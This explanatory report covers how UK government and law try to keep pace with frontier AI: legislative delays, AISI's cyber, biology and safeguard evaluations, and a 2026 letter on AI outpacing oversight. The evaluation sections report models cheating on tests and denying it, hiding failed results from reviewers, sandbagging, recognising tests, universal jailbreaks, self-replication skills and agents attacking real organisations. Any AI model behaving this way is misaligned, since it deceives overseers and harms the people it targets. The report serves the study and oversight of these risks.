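# How a national government can keep pace with frontier AI: testing institutes, regulatory sandboxes and adaptive legislation

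## Why legislation falls behind frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. The same model can write software, summarise a medical record and draft a fraudulent email, so no single ministry or regulator is responsible for it. Developers release new models within months of one another, while an act of parliament usually takes years. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it.

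Governments have tried several ways to narrow the gap between frontier AI and the law. Some have founded institutes to test models, or have sought access to models before their public release. Some let ministers update rules without a new act, or let firms try out products under supervision. Others include a review deadline or an expiry date in the statute. Which of these measures helps depends on what takes up the time between a change in the technology and a change in the law. The United Kingdom is a useful example because it has tried or debated most of them.

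### Who governs frontier AI in the United Kingdom

Ministers, chiefly those in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set policy and bring bills to Parliament, where the House of Commons and the House of Lords debate and pass them. Regulators then apply the law sector by sector. Ofcom handles communications and online safety, the Financial Conduct Authority finance, the Information Commissioner's Office personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority market power.

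Governments have deliberately not given any of these regulators specific responsibility for frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces a preference for existing regulators through several governments. A July 2022 policy paper stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". A financial regulator can therefore ask how a bank uses a model, but nobody supervises the company that trained it. Ministers had already listed drawbacks of this approach in their 2021 AI strategy, including inconsistent rules across sectors and overlapping mandates.

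ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 and raised doubts about whether the UK's existing approach was enough. In 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that tests models. AISI is not a regulator and cannot fine a developer or block a release. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill.

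### Acts, instruments and Henry VIII powers

Primary legislation consists of acts that Parliament passes after full debate. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers granted by an act, usually as statutory instruments. Secondary legislation makes up most of the UK's general public law, according to the Hansard Society's guide *Delegated Legislation*. Parliament lacks the time and capacity to settle every technical detail in an act, so it sets a framework and leaves the detail to ministers.

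How Parliament scrutinises an instrument depends on its parent act. Under the most common procedure, used for around two-thirds of instruments, the minister signs the rules first and they stand unless Parliament rejects them within 40 days. Under the "draft affirmative" procedure, the minister must wait for a debate and a vote, which normally takes four to six weeks. Instruments pass quickly partly because members can almost never amend them, only accept or refuse them, and they hardly ever refuse. The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections between 1950 and June 2022, and the Commons had not rejected one since 1979.

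A Henry VIII power goes further, letting ministers use secondary legislation to amend or disapply primary legislation. The name refers to the king's supposed preference for ruling by proclamation, according to UK Parliament's *Henry VIII clauses*. A Lords committee looks closely at any bill that contains such a clause, because it moves power from Parliament to ministers. The label can mislead, though, because ministers need a Henry VIII power even to correct an out-of-date name in an act, while some ordinary delegated powers affect the daily lives of millions.

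Ministers want such powers because parliament has little time for new acts. *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (Carr, 2026) gives the example of electric scooters, which remain illegal on public roads and pavements years after the Department for Transport proposed a bill to deal with them. Carr declares an interest, having spent three years developing proposals for broader powers of this kind, but the example holds up regardless. The scooter bill was held up by competition for parliamentary time, and a bill on AI faces the same competition.

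### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) did much to popularize the phrase "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that legislators write statutes as if society and technology stood still, that the institutions that could revise those statutes have become slower, and that each fault makes the other worse.

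His best example of a static statute concerns smog. In 1990 the US Congress imposed a series of increasingly strict duties on states with too much ozone in the air. It tied those duties to the ozone standard then in force, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer matched it, and years of litigation followed. In food law, a 1958 clause banned any additive that caused cancer in animals, on the assumption that such substances were rare. Scientists soon found traces of possible carcinogens in almost all food, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996. Marchant picked these cases because they went wrong, so they show how a statute becomes outdated but not how often that happens.

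David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or urban air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but roads, suburbs, fuel supply and jobs all depended on the car. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping a decision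 correctable costs money, and that somebody in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have said how much to spend on watching for it. Croy's answer is that ignorance is never so complete. A government considering the electric car in 1990 knew a good deal from the petrol car, and most technologies are likewise partly foreseeable.

Frontier AI seems to be in the same position. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to it and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after developers had deployed it widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, acting early may entrench a poorly targeted rule, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

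The pacing problem should be kept distinct from Collingridge's, because solving one can make the other worse. A parliament that could legislate in a month would solve the pacing problem but run into Collingridge's, since it would be writing rules on a month's evidence.

### The objection that law already applies

Some lawyers think the image of law chasing technology is confused. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observed that people who complain that the law has failed to "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. The law applies to all conduct, including conduct that uses new technology. Killing someone with a new device is still murder, and using a chatbot to swindle a pensioner is fraud even without an AI act.

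Courts also adapt the law without waiting for a legislature, since judges, unlike parliaments, cannot decline to answer a question because it is new. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex was formed. Acceptance by telephone took effect on receipt, while a different rule applied to the post. Telex was written, like a letter, but instantaneous, like a telephone call, and the court applied the telephone rule.

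In a later article, Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorted the complaints about lag into four:

- A new technology may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it.
- Existing rules may apply to it in an uncertain way.
- Existing rules may catch too much or too little.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

The sorting matters because courts can clear up much of the uncertainty themselves, whereas a special law usually has to come from a legislature. She argued that technology-neutral wording may treat today's technologies fairly but cannot guarantee the same for later ones, so agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep working on the law after it is passed.

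In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) takes the objection much further. He holds that existing tort, contract and criminal law is ready for AI, and that legislators who write for a new technology codify answers "before the questions have even stabilized". Incumbents help shape the rules, which then protect them. Procedural requirements for rulemaking accumulate until agencies stop updating their rules, a process American lawyers call ossification. Marchant also cites ossification, but as a reason to build faster procedures, whereas Dickinson sees it as a reason to leave the law as it is.

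The objection is largely right about uses of AI, and it weakens many demands for new statutes. It applies less to the gap that frontier models create. A civil court acts after someone has been harmed and brought a case. The general law of fraud and negligence doesn't require a developer to let a government test a model before release, or make any official responsible for noticing that a new model can do something dangerous. Creating those duties would take special laws, the first item in Bennett Moses's list. Whether the danger justifies such laws depends on the risk, which evidence that parliaments are slow cannot establish. Dickinson's warning about premature detail still applies, mainly as an argument for acts that fix little and leave much open to revision.

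### Measuring the delay

Suppose a model gains a new ability, and a law that deals with it takes effect L months later. The delay divides into stages:

L = time to detect + time to decide + time to draft and pass + time to bring into force

The detection stage ends when the government has evidence of the new ability, and the decision stage ends when ministers settle what to do. The drafting and passing stage ends when the text becomes law, which in the UK happens at Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. The last stage ends when people have to obey the law.

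If capability on some measure doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of L months. With a delay of 36 months and a doubling time of six months, systems are 2^6, or 64, times as capable on that measure when the law takes effect as the ones that prompted it.

The factor depends heavily on d. Over 36 months, a measure that doubles every three months grows by a factor of 4,096. One that doubles every year grows by a factor of 8, and one that doubles every two years, as Gordon Moore forecast for computer chips in 1975, grows by a little under 3. Cutting d months from any stage of the delay halves the factor. With a doubling time of six months, halving the entire delay from 36 months to 18 reduces the factor from 64 to 8.

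None of these numbers measures risk. The formula suits only a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate, which the OECD has used in its work on AI's possible paths to 2030. A score of 50 on a test marked out of 100, for example, cannot rise 64-fold. Even a 64-fold rise in task length might matter little to a regulator if it is from one minute to about an hour, but a great deal if it is from one hour to 64.

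The formula is useful for comparing one delay with another but poor for forecasting. Harm depends on who can get the model, how well its safeguards work, what defenders can do with the same tools, and whether the ability being measured is what a dangerous project lacked. Risk could stay flat through five doublings and jump at the sixth. The safety report describes capabilities as "jagged", because systems that excel at hard problems still fail at some that look easy. Xavier therefore warns against assuming that a system with a high benchmark score will be reliable in a public office. The formula also assumes that d is constant, but the OECD's scenarios range from a plateau to faster progress, and its analysts could not rule any of them out.

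### Two statutes against the clock

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online platforms responsible for tackling illegal content and protecting children, took about six years to become law. The government made its first policy commitments in a 2017 green paper, a document for early discussion. *Online Safety Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, dates the later stages: a white paper with firm proposals in April 2019, the government's response to the consultation in December 2020, a draft bill in May 2021 and formal introduction on 17 March 2022. The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023). By then, eight Secretaries of State had been responsible for the policy, as Carnegie UK's *It's (nearly) here* (2023) noted.

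Platforms still had nothing specific to comply with, and Ofcom took almost 14 more months to publish its first codes of practice, on 16 December 2024. Services then had until 16 March 2025 to assess their risks, according to Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance*. The first duties took effect that month and the child safety duties in July 2025, as the law firm Wiggin (2026) records. The biggest services waited longer to learn of their extra obligations. Ofcom published the register naming those services on 10 July 2026, along with draft codes for consultation, according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026).

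The EU AI Act took about as long, though by a different route. Ritchie and colleagues date the EU's AI strategy and expert group to 2018 and its white paper to February 2020. The European Commission proposed the regulation in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the final text in June 2024. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The original text left most other duties until August 2026 or later, and the EU has since amended it.

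| Stage | UK Online Safety Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | April 2019 to December 2020: 20 months | February 2020 to April 2021: 14 months |
| Draft and pass | December 2020 to October 2023: 34 months | April 2021 to June 2024: 38 months |
| Bring into force | October 2023 to March 2025: 17 months | June 2024 to August 2025: 14 months |
| White paper to first duties (UK) or model duties (EU) | 71 months | 66 months |

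The boundaries between stages are approximate. The Commission drafted its text during the period the table counts as deciding, and the table omits detection because nobody can date its start. Even so, both totals, 66 and 71 months, are far above the 36 months in the worked example. With a six-month doubling time, 66 months allow eleven doublings, a factor of 2,048, and 71 months give a factor of about 3,600. With a one-year doubling time, the factors are roughly 45 and 60.

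In the British case, a faster parliamentary timetable alone would have left most of the delay in place. Ministers and officials used 35 of the 71 months before they introduced the bill, which then spent 19 months in Parliament. Ofcom and the platforms needed another 17 months afterwards. Both statutes were broad and contested, so a short bill on frontier models might move faster.

Slowness helped in one way, because both texts were still before legislators when ChatGPT appeared. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no chapter on general-purpose models, and the negotiators added one before they finished. If the EU had completed its act in summer 2022, it would have had to reopen the law almost immediately.

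### Which instrument shortens which stage

A testing institute shortens detection, because its staff can find a new ability by examining a model instead of waiting for an incident or a news story. Standing legal powers over developers shorten decision, because Parliament has already settled who may act and on what grounds, and officials need only judge whether a case qualifies. Secondary legislation shortens drafting and passing. Once the text is ready, a draft affirmative instrument takes four to six weeks, whereas the Online Safety Bill spent 19 months in Parliament. Bringing rules into force is harder to speed up, since a regulator must still write guidance and firms need time to follow it. Review clauses, which require someone to reassess a law by a set date or after a set event, shorten a later stage, correction. This is the time a mistaken or outdated rule stays in force, and L does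 not include it.

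## How a government institute tests frontier models

AISI exists to find out what a new model can do before an incident reveals it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the institute in November 2023. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

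An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. For example, in late 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's models with Zero Energy, a simulated break-in to a company's computer network.

### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI starts by choosing which risks to study. It concentrates on AI abilities that matter to national security and public safety, chiefly hacking, chemistry and biology, and the skills a system would need to act without human control. It also tests developers' safeguards and studies effects on society, such as political persuasion. Hacking gets particular attention because a program's owner and a thief can use the same skill to find its security flaws.

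By spring 2026, AISI needed a harder hacking test. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Last Ones and Zero Energy are both cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a target, where the model must work out a long sequence of steps by itself.

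Building the replacement took five months. According to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. The range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak path in earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted path and followed many recommended cyber defence practices, so a model had to find its own way in.

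AISI then needed access to the model. Developers give it access to checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, through an online interface, sometimes before the public release or with different safeguards from the public version. AISI relies on their agreement because it has no legal power to demand a model. Constantin reports that OpenAI provided GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and that AISI tested it between 10 and 13 November 2026 with the safeguards against hacking turned off.

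The safeguards were off because a model that refuses a request scores zero even if it could have done the job. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation". Much of this effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, use tools and split up long jobs. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate with the better scaffold as with the ordinary one.

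A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. For question sets, AISI asks people with doctorates to answer the same questions. For Zero Energy, it compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

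The five hours reported in headlines was the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is good evidence that its success rate on this particular network is at least about 78%, but does not prove that it always succeeds. If each run has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p^12, which falls below 5% when p is under about 0.78.

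EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that the simulated network was smaller than a typical corporate one, had no internet connection and had no security team on duty. An early configuration error also let the models reach internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of bounds, although neither obtained login credentials that way. The lack of a security team is probably the most important difference from a real company, because an attack that lasts 15 hours gives an alert team ample time to notice it.

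Results go to the developer and to government. AISI concluded that its findings supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI defines that threshold as the ability to turn high-level objectives into novel, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after the tests ended. AISI published its results on 1 December, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. Ministers can learn the results before publication because AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister.

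### The Inspect software

AISI built testing software called Inspect and released it as open source in 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets out how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. In a biology test, the dataset would hold questions and reference answers, the solver might let the model search the web before replying, and the scorer would compare its replies with the reference answers. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can run the same test on a new model, or keep the model and try a better solver.

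Testing agents takes more than asking questions and marking the answers, because agents run commands that could damage real systems. Inspect can confine those commands to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment unrelated to a regulatory sandbox. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for building sandboxes, and tools for reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

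Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, and they think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, assurance firms and developers. Common software makes it easier for one institute to check another's result, but a flaw in the software affects everyone who relies on it. Marking is a particular weakness because open-ended answers are too numerous for people to mark, so another language model often does it. AISI has had to develop statistical methods for checking how reliable those automatic markers are.

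### Results on hacking and autonomy

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is AISI's broadest set of published results. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 but does not name them, so readers can follow the trend but cannot compare developers. AISI promised regular editions, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no second one, and it has published newer findings as separate posts.

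AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone early in a security career, less than 9% of the time. By late 2025, the best models completed them half the time. During 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires at least ten years' experience.

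Another measure is task length, the time a human expert would need to complete a task. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% chance of success grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and treated that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time, so on this measure d in the delay formula was eight months or less. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length had been doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The lengths are experts' estimates, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

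Cyber ranges show the speed of change best. The Trends Report describes a range with nine stages, but AISI gave results for only the first three. Models were increasingly able to pass the easiest but seldom passed the other two. Four months after that report, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's multi-step simulations, from end to end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of these simulations, and by the end of the year two models had solved Zero Energy.

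Once a leading developer's model has an ability, other developers' models tend to gain it too. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, matched the cyber performance of frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also tested the open-weight Kimi K3 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and they found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. The gap suggests that if AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, officials may have around half a year before people can run something similar on their own machines, where no developer can monitor or block them.

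On autonomy, models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. AISI also measures skills that a system would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks testing these skills, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The tasks were simplified, and AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there.

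### Results in biology and chemistry

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than them in relative terms, which works out to a score of around 61%.

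A model that can answer questions may not be able to help with laboratory work, so AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and marked them out of ten. A score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them carried out in a real laboratory to check that the marks were accurate. Models also overtook experts at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The best model scored a little over 80%, compared with 44% for the experts.

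The most telling design compares people with and without a model. AISI gave non-experts the task of writing a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%.

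A study of this kind comes closer to measuring what a minister would want to know, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do. The gain is large for writing a plan, but carrying it out takes materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI did find in internal studies, however, that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Models in 2025 still could not complete some tasks from start to finish. They could find the pieces of DNA needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but had trouble putting them together in the right order.

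### Results on safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often use additional software to monitor conversations. AISI tests these defences by trying to break through them. In every system it had tested by late 2025, it found what it calls a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request.

The effort needed to defeat safeguards varied widely. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, roughly 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection that several companies had added. But simple attacks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much weaker for requests outside biology. Open-weight models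 had the weakest safeguards, because anyone who has the model can remove them.

More capable models were not reliably safer. When AISI compared general ability with resistance to attack, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into its defences. This is the most useful of the safeguard findings for a government, because it means that protection depends on a choice companies make and does not come automatically with the next model. Even an imperfect defence gives hospitals, banks and software firms time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available.

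### What a test cannot show

Success in a test shows that a model can do something under the test's conditions, but failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it might have done so with a better scaffold or more computing time. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the most a model can do, because it often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen task), does not give it the maximum computing time and does not always build a special scaffold. Evaluators therefore usually treat their results as lower bounds. In 2026 AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing time changed both agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Its remedy is to spend more on elicitation and to use software that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

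The lower-bound rule fails when a model cheats, because a model that reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut can score higher than its skill warrants. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber tasks and found it in all five. Most of the models would not admit it when asked. Evaluators look for cheating by reading transcripts, with software to pick out the suspicious ones, but a long test produces far more text than a person can check.

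Sampling error is easier to handle. AISI normally runs each task ten times, works out the success rate for each task, and averages those rates. It calculates the standard error, a measure of how far the average might be off by chance, as

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the task success rates and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, or four percentage points, so a two-point lead for one model over another would mean little. The formula treats the tasks as independent samples of an ability. It cannot tell anyone whether the tasks resemble a real attack or a real laboratory.

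Tests also saturate, meaning that every new model passes and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first two Astra models that AISI tried on it both succeeded. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The usual response is to build a harder test, but that is difficult to keep doing when a test takes five months to build and models' ability doubles every few months. Evaluators can still compare models by time and cost after the pass rate reaches 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed 36% of the time and 39% of the money that GPT-6 Astra had needed.

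Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only under test would pass and then behave differently in use. AISI has confirmed that models can subtly underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, when instructed to. By late 2025, it had not found them doing so without instruction. An automated search of more than 2,700 past transcripts found no stated intention to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed an intention that a model did not write down.

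*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs in an AISI evaluation. Such suspicion makes good behaviour harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. The problem is also hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in an isolated environment that it had tried to make anonymous, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. Evaluators try to make tests more realistic. They also use detectors that read a model's output and others trained on its internal activity, but both kinds became less accurate when AISI moved to a larger model and a more complicated task.

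A more obvious constraint is the short time before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the range for four days, and the model launched a week after testing began. A week is long enough for automated runs if the range already exists, but too short for a trial that recruits volunteers and sends them to a laboratory. Evaluators work around this by building tests in advance, testing earlier versions of a model and continuing to test after release, but the version they test before release may differ from the one the public gets.

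Testing has its own dangers. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on. AISI's containment had been too weak for an institute that tests models' most dangerous abilities, which needs stronger containment than an ordinary user does. AISI tightened the security of its tests and acknowledged in October that work remained.

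### The letter of 29 November 2026

Two days before AISI published the Zero Energy results, de Zoete and AISI's research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the use of AI to build AI. Burnham's office released the four-page letter on 30 November as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI told Burnham that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system develops the next with no human involved, "has come a lot closer in recent months".

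It argues that companies are handing more of their research to AI systems, which could speed up progress and leave less time to assess each new model. It also argues that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and AISI knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If both points hold, AI systems could take over the work of building AI while people become less able to monitor it.

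AISI used different evidence for automation and oversight. For automation, as Faisal reports, it relied on the companies' own figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A testing institute cannot check these figures by examining a model, because they describe what happens inside a company. For oversight, AISI had its own tests. GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers in one AISI evaluation, and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed.

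De Zoete and Burnikell stated the shortcomings of current techniques flatly, but wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. That sentence gives no probability or date. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, also notes that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

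Burnham read the "highly uncertain" caveat aloud on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He used stronger language himself, telling MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The official announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), included the tipping point warning but left out the words "highly uncertain".

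He announced several steps that day:

- a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair
- a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to negotiate during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027
- four principles for that agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit
- details of new international standards, which AISI would publish before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December
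- an offer of AISI's expertise to other countries, and of its independent evaluations to AI companies

These steps set up meetings, principles and offers, but they do not oblige developers to do anything. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He feared that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed a law, according to Constantin's *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had just listed the lack of such powers among the gaps in British law.

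It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and had asked AISI to publish it. He had committed the UK to work on international standards in a speech to the United Nations in September. A cyberattack, which officials thought was AI-assisted, had also just forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. The letter looks more like evidence the prime minister wanted made public to support a course he was already taking than the start of the policy. The testing institute was still useful to him, because he could quote his own government's scientists instead of relying on the companies' accounts of themselves.

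### Whether an evaluation has changed a release or a policy

The best-supported effect of testing is on safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual accounts, note that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to work with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide use. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had used early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to identify risks in advance, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If developers fixed even some of what AISI found, the public got better-protected models than it otherwise would have. How many faults they fixed, and whether they would have found the same ones themselves,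 is not public.

No published AISI result is known to have delayed or stopped a release. Zero Energy could plausibly have done so, since AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network without human help. OpenAI launched the model four days after the tests ended. The launch was not necessarily reckless, because OpenAI had reached its own "Critical" rating and the public version ran with the safeguards that AISI had asked OpenAI to switch off for the tests. But the government's test confirmed the company's judgement without visibly changing it.

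The evidence from policy is somewhat better. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 had drawn interest from other governments (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Also in April, Kendall and Jarvis's letter *AI cyber threats* (2026) warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. The timing is consistent with AISI's evaluation having prompted the letter, though Anthropic's own announcements could have done so instead. The link to testing is firmer in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which draws on three years of testing to propose practices that could later become formal standards. AISI said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

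Outsiders have trouble judging any of this because most of the communication is private. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until that report. Neither a finding that quietly changed a launch nor one that a company ignored would leave a public trace. In September 2026 a Commons committee complained, in a letter on UK Parliament's website, that it had waited almost two months for AISI to answer a request for a meeting, and that the date it was offered fell when MPs were away.

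## Staff, money and computing power for testing institutes

In October 2025 ministers planned to keep AISI at about its existing size until 2030, although the models it tests were improving month by month. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

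A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. If the new money covers the same four years, the average budget rises from £60 million to £90 million a year.

A testing institute needs computing power, researchers who could work at a frontier developer, and premises where they can handle secrets and dangerous software. Most of this is hard to get quickly, whatever the institute's budget.

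### Hiring people whom developers also want

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the time of DSIT's 2025–26 accounts (DSIT, 2026). Ordinary civil service hiring would have made that difficult, because the law requires departments to fill posts through fair and open competition. That takes time, and AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying.

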